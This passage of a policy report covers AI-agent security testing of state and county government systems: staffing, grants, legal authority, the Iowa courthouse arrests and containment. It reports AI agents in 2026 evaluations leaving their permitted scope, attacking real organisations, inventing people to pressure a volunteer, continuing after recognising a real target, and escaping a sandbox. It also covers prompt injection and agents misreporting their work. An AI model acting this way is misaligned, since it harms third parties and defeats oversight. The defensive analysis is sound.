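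These centres are good at detecting intrusions, but they usually lack the authority to repair a county's server. One chief told Deloitte that the state's analysts still have to ask local coordinators before taking some actions, and that this is too slow against current attackers. A state could add a small group of technicians who travel between counties and fix what the tests find. Five of them would cost about $480,000 a year at the wage above. For a state with many small counties, hiring them is probably a better first step than buying an AI testing programme, because they would be useful from the day they started.

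National Guard units are more useful in an emergency than for routine maintenance. After hackers attacked St. Paul in July 2025, Minnesota's governor sent the Guard's cyber specialists to help. The city declined to pay a ransom, shut down much of its network, and had about 3,500 employees reset their passwords in person. Guard members can bring skills from civilian jobs that a city couldn't afford, but most serve part-time, and a governor can't call them up every month to install patches. The Guard is also a target. The Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon took diagrams of an Army National Guard network and personal data about its members, ITIF reports.

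University clinics, in which supervised students assess a town's or school's security, are cheaper. At least one state told Deloitte that it already arranges this. Students could list a town's systems, find former employees' accounts and check an AI agent's simpler reports. But students leave at the end of term, and a town may not want a changing group of them to hold a list of its worst weaknesses. A clinic needs a permanent supervisor who keeps that list secure and follows up on repairs.

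Texas is also trying volunteers through Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that brings people and technology from cybersecurity and AI companies to the water sector, according to StateScoop. Like a grant, the pilot can fix many problems quickly, but someone will still have to look after the plants when it ends.

Grants tied to repairs would put pressure on governments that have staff but give security a low priority. A state could offer a county $50,000, paying $20,000 at once and the rest after a second test shows that ten serious weaknesses are gone. The tester should choose the ten, because the county might pick the easiest. Counties with no technician would need the full amount up front to make the repairs, so the state should send them people instead. The state should also handle the federal paperwork, which ITIF warns can take up the time of the same few employees who protect the network.

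Repairs will interrupt services whichever approach a state chooses. *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that experts say state and local governments should treat outages as a "new normal" because people are discovering so many more flaws. A county can prepare by keeping paper forms and telling residents in advance when a website will be unavailable. Otherwise officials may postpone a repair because they fear complaints more than a possible attack.

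### Whether testing leads to repair

No state has published figures that show whether AI tests lead to more repairs. Half of the security chiefs in the NASCIO-Deloitte survey said that measuring the effectiveness of their work was one of their main projects, so some states may soon be able to tell. But the federal government has made it harder to compare states. FEMA said in June 2026 that grant recipients no longer have to complete the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, so future rounds may cover fewer governments.

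A state that plans to test 40 counties could choose the order at random to learn whether the tests help. It could test 20 in the first six months and the other 20 in the next six, and scan the internet-facing systems of all 40 every week. The scans would find some of the same weaknesses in both groups. If half of those weaknesses disappeared within 20 days in the tested counties and within 35 days in the counties still waiting, the tests would probably be the reason for the difference.

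The state would also need to count the weaknesses that the AI tests did not report, because technicians might fix everything in the test report and neglect the rest, without making more repairs overall. The tests could still be worthwhile if they had picked the most dangerous weaknesses. An independent red team could check this by trying to reach the same records before and after the repairs.

The travelling technicians could visit half of the counties in each group, also chosen at random. If repairs sped up only where the technicians went, the state should hire more of them before it buys more tests. If tests made little difference without the technicians but a large difference with them, the state should pay for both together. If the counties with tests alone repaired their systems just as fast, the problem was finding the weaknesses, and the state could expand testing without waiting for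 new staff.

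## Legal authority and safety when AI tests live government systems

A state that wants to test 40 counties' networks needs permission from all 40 first, because breaking into a network without permission is a crime. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to intentionally access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Every state has a similar law, which local prosecutors can enforce. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy does not bind local prosecutors.

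Permission to test a live government system should be in writing and come from a body with authority over the system. It should list the systems, dates and methods the test covers and the people who can stop it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. A tester with a valid county login could therefore still break the law by opening a database that the permission doesn't cover.

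No court appears to have decided who is responsible when an AI agent does this by mistake. The federal law requires intent, which might protect a tester who had set sensible limits, but the database's owner could still try to sue.

### A system with several owners

Suppose a county caseworker uses a county laptop to log in to the state's benefits system, which a private supplier runs on servers rented from Amazon. The county can permit a test of the laptop, but only the state can permit a test of the benefits accounts. The supplier must also agree, because it controls the software and may keep other states' records on the same servers. Amazon has its own rules about what customers may test on its cloud.

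If the supplier refuses, the agent has to stop at the login page. The state can ask for the results of the supplier's own latest test, and can write a right to test into the next contract, though the supplier may charge more for that. Collecting the signatures also takes time, and a county may well put off the whole test until it has them. It would do better to test its own laptops while it waits.

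### The arrests at an Iowa courthouse

In 2019 Iowa's state courts hired the security company Coalfire to test their computers and buildings. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the contract let Coalfire's testers pose as staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but not force doors open or interfere with alarms. Two testers, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, did the physical tests. Their *Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says the courts authorised tests at five sites and specifically asked for covert entry after hours. At one of these sites, a state trooper found the two men, confirmed that they had permission and let them carry on.

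Early on 11 September, the testers found an unlocked door at the Dallas County courthouse. They closed it, then slipped the latch with a piece of plastic to show that the lock was weak. An alarm went off, and they waited for the police. They gave the officers a letter naming state employees who could vouch for them. The officers called some of these employees and told the testers they were free to go.

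Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and ordered their arrest. Leonard thought slipping the latch broke the ban on forcing doors. He also thought the men had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One person named in the letter had not answered the phone, and another said he did not believe the men had permission to break into buildings. The men spent most of a day in jail before their release on $100,000 bail. Prosecutors charged them with burglary and possessing burglary tools, later reduced the charges to trespass, and dropped the case on 30 January 2020. Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020) was conciliatory and said the sheriff had meant to protect the county's citizens.

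The main dispute was about authority, because the state courts used the building but the county owned it. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, said the company had not understood how ownership was divided. The client had also asked Coalfire not to warn local police, and state officials had not warned them either. After the arrests, court officials said they had not expected tests outside business hours. State senators held hearings, and one complained that a branch of government had "contracted with a company to commit crimes".

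In 2021 the testers sued the county and the sheriff for false arrest, defamation and malicious prosecution, among other claims. The county replied that the state's court administrator had no authority to let anyone into a county-owned courthouse, according to Breached.Company's *A Chilling Precedent for Cybersecurity Professionals* (2026). In January 2026, days before the trial, the county agreed to pay $600,000 without admitting liability. The testers' lawyer called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). He added that the courts had legal immunity, so the testers could not hold their own client to account.

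Because the case ended in a settlement, no judge ruled on whether the state could authorise the test. The current county attorney has said he would prosecute if it happened again, and the Iowa Supreme Court has banned such tests at its buildings. Chris Nickerson, who runs a rival testing company, blamed Coalfire for poor planning and said testers should ask whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agree. The arrest is hard to defend, since officers had already confirmed the job was genuine, but a signed letter from the county would probably have prevented it.

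### Agents that leave the permitted area

The officers in Iowa had time to make phone calls, but an agent that finds a state password on a county laptop could log in to the state's system seconds later, before anyone had checked whether its permission covered that system. The instruction to stop at the boundary therefore needs to be enforced by a technical barrier, such as network rules that let the agent reach only approved addresses.

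Several incidents in 2026 showed why instructions alone are not enough. In July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

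AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents' instructions listed the networks they could attack and some they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not finish the task within the rules. Some commentators thought AISI should not have been surprised. The security researcher Bruce Schneier read the published instructions and thought it fair to say that the models had acted "beyond their authorized scope" (Schneier on Security, *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

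*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at a testing partner had left them connected. In one exercise, the imaginary target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but did not stop. In a different exercise, a newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

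Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. That may be right, but it would do little to reassure a county whose records an agent had copied. By the end of July, the company had made contact with two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

These models ran without their usual safeguards, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. But a government red team would also need a model with weaker safeguards.

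AISI is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It wrote that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". With such controls, an agent may miss a real attack route that runs through a neighbour's system, and someone has to keep the list of approved addresses up to date. A person also still has to watch the test, because barriers can fail. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's counterpart to the NSA, reported that OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment in July by exploiting a zero-day, then entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

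### Interrupted services

An AI agent can do damage even when it tests only the systems it is permitted to test. Old servers may crash under heavy traffic, and repeated wrong passwords can lock accounts. If a county's accounts lock after five wrong passwords, an agent that tries six on each of the county's 150 accounts will lock out every employee, including the people who answer emergency calls.

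The usual safeguards are limits on speed and on password attempts, recent backups, and a technician on duty who can stop the test. They can make the test longer and add overtime pay. A test that sends 500,000 requests takes about 83 minutes at 100 requests a second, but about 28 hours at five a second. A benefits office can schedule the test for a weekend when no payments are due, but an emergency call centre is always in use, which is a good reason to test a copy of its systems instead.

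### Misleading text and false reports

An agent reads text from the system it is testing, and some of that text may contain instructions, a problem called prompt injection. An intruder already inside a county server could leave a note claiming that the server is out of scope, hoping the agent will skip it. The intruder could also try to make the agent send its findings to an outside address. In AISI's exercise, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website and later agents used them, which suggests that agents do act on what they find.

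The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with CISA, the NSA, the NCSC and the Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends filtering what agents read and having another agent check each new task against the rules. Filters miss some attacks and block some harmless text, however, and every extra check makes the test slower and more expensive. Network limits also help, because an agent misled by a false note still cannot send data to an address it cannot reach. But they would not stop a false note from making the agent skip a server. To catch that, a person has to compare the systems tested with those listed in the permission.

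False reports were common in the 2025 university experiment. On a live system, a false report can cause an outage, for example if a department takes its benefits website offline to fix a flaw that does not exist. The usual safeguard is to make the agent prove each finding, but proof often requires exploiting the flaw, which is the step most likely to break something. For a fragile system, the agent could report a suspected flaw and leave a person to confirm it on a copy of the system.

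The joint guidance also warns that agents may misrepresent what they did or conceal flaws they have found. It recommends keeping logs where the agent cannot change them. Staff can then check the agent's report against an independent record, though reading long logs takes time.

### Attacks that look like tests

Regular testing lets intruders pass off their traffic as a test. Programs usually send a label that identifies them to the servers they contact, and the FBI warned in December that attackers may change this label to include words such as "authorized" or "security-scan". A technician who knows that the state tests the county every month might see the label and ignore the traffic. The label is not evidence of permission, because anyone can write one.

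The tool's name is weak evidence too, because researchers and red teams also run ARTEX, as The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) notes.

An owner can confirm a real test in a few steps:

1. Before the test, the tester gives a named person at the county the dates, the systems and the fixed internet addresses that the agent will use.
2. When an alert appears, staff check it against that list.
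3. If it matches, they call the tester on a number from the signed permission, never one that came with the traffic.
4. If they still have doubts, they ask the tester to pause. If the traffic continues, they treat it as an attack.

Fixed addresses are important because cloud companies reassign theirs, and the FBI advises system owners to investigate an address before blocking it. Activity from the tester's address could still come from an intruder who has taken over the tester's computer, so staff can also compare alerts with the agent's log. If the county receives 500 alerts during a test and the log accounts for 480, staff should investigate the other 20.

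In a covert test, only the trusted person who can step in should have the list. That person has to be available day and night throughout the test, and a small county might have to borrow someone from the state.

### Protecting the findings

A report on 20 departments' weaknesses would save a spy months of work. The state should encrypt it, keep it off the networks it describes, and record who opens it. Technicians need only the findings for their own systems. The tester should delete its copies after the repairs. Each system's owner should change any password the agent found, because it now also appears in the agent's logs.

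Residents and journalists can request government documents under public-records law, so the results of a security test may become public. Many states exempt security assessments. Texas, for example, makes reports on the vulnerability of government computers confidential. A state should check its own exemption before it commissions a test and make sure the exemption also covers copies held by counties and contractors.

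But secrecy can also protect a department that has ignored its flaws for years. Atlanta's auditor reported how many severe vulnerabilities the city had, and for how long, without giving details that would help intruders find them. States could likewise publish the number of serious findings, the number repaired and the typical time to repair.

### What the AI company receives

If the agent uses a hosted model, much of what it reads goes to the AI company. That can include source code, passwords, network addresses and residents' records. The contract should specify how long the company keeps this material, who can read it, and whether the company may train models on it. Running an open-weight model on the state's own computers avoids sending the material to the company, but the state would have to buy and maintain the hardware, and the model might be less capable at testing.

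On 4 December the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found Anthropic and OpenAI vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers. The report cited two people familiar with the matter who said the companies are at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government.

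Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, and that it limits what it publishes about its security to avoid helping attackers, according to AsiaOne. OpenAI did not immediately respond, and Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic's reply is a fair reason for caution, since an outside assessor could miss protections that the company keeps secret, but it does not show that the rating is wrong.

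The scale also measures how well a company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), not how well it protects customers' data. Hackers who can steal one might be able to steal the other, but the rating does not establish that. Suppliers also pose a risk. In April, unauthorised users reportedly got into the restricted Mythos Preview through another company's systems on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* (2026).

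A state should assume that a foreign government might one day read what its AI agent sends. It can remove residents' names from test data and replace real passwords with markers before the text leaves its network. It can also repair the worst flaws within days, so that a stolen report describing them is worth much less.

### What official guidance allows

The joint guidance of May 2026 is stricter than what some of the agencies that issued it do or plan to do. It tells organisations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Read literally, that rules out letting an agent break into a live benefits system on its own. Yet the NCSC plans to use red agents on critical infrastructure through Cyber Shield, and the NSA already offers autonomous tests of contractors' networks.

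The agencies differ mostly in emphasis. In its short summary of the guidance, CISA (2026) stresses limited access and human oversight but leaves out the restriction to low-risk tasks. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy only as their confidence grows. The NCSC's Dave Chismon would judge each use on its own risks.

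All this advice is compatible with gradual testing. The joint guidance also calls for human approval where a mistake would be serious. Cybersecurity Dive quotes system resets and the deletion of critical records among its examples. The guidance recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity and refusing access to unregistered agents. A county that did this for its testing agents would also find it easier to recognise an intruder posing as one.

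### Which systems to test, and when to go further

The table applies this advice to a state that is just starting. In every case, it needs permission from each owner.

| System | Reasonable AI test now | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and settings | AI reads a copy without passwords or personal data | Private code, if the AI company's terms allow it |
| Public websites and staff portals | Live test, with a person approving each break-in attempt | Approval only for risky actions |
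| Benefits, payroll and court records | Full test of a copy with invented data | Limited live test at a quiet time |
| A supplier's shared system | Supplier's own test environment | Live test, if the supplier can keep other customers' data out of reach |
| Emergency calls and water controls | Simulation or spare equipment | Backup site that is disconnected from the live service |

Testing a copy is safer than testing the live system, but it can miss the most important errors. A clean copy of a payroll system, for example, will not contain the forgotten account that someone added to the real one in 2014. The state should copy the real settings where it can and replace only the data. It also has to protect the copy, because an intruder could use it to learn how the original works.

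Before moving to the next step, the state should have a record of every outage in earlier tests, every attempt by the agent to leave the permitted area, and how long staff took to stop it in unannounced drills. Attempts that the network blocked should count as failures by the agent, even though they did no harm. The state could also plant misleading notes on test systems and count how often the agent obeyed them.

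To be 95% confident that an AI agent leaves the permitted area in fewer than 1% of tests, a state would need about 300 tests in a row in which the agent stayed inside it. A state that tested each of 20 departments once a month would take 15 months to run that many.

By then the AI company will probably have replaced the model several times, so the agent's record will be out of date. The record of the barriers around the agent stays useful for longer, because the state can keep the same network rules and stop procedures when the model changes. The state should still repeat the drills with each new model, since a more capable one may get past the barriers.

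Even a 1% risk that a test will interrupt service is too high for some systems. If a state tested 100 live emergency call centres once a month at that risk, it would cause about one interruption a month.
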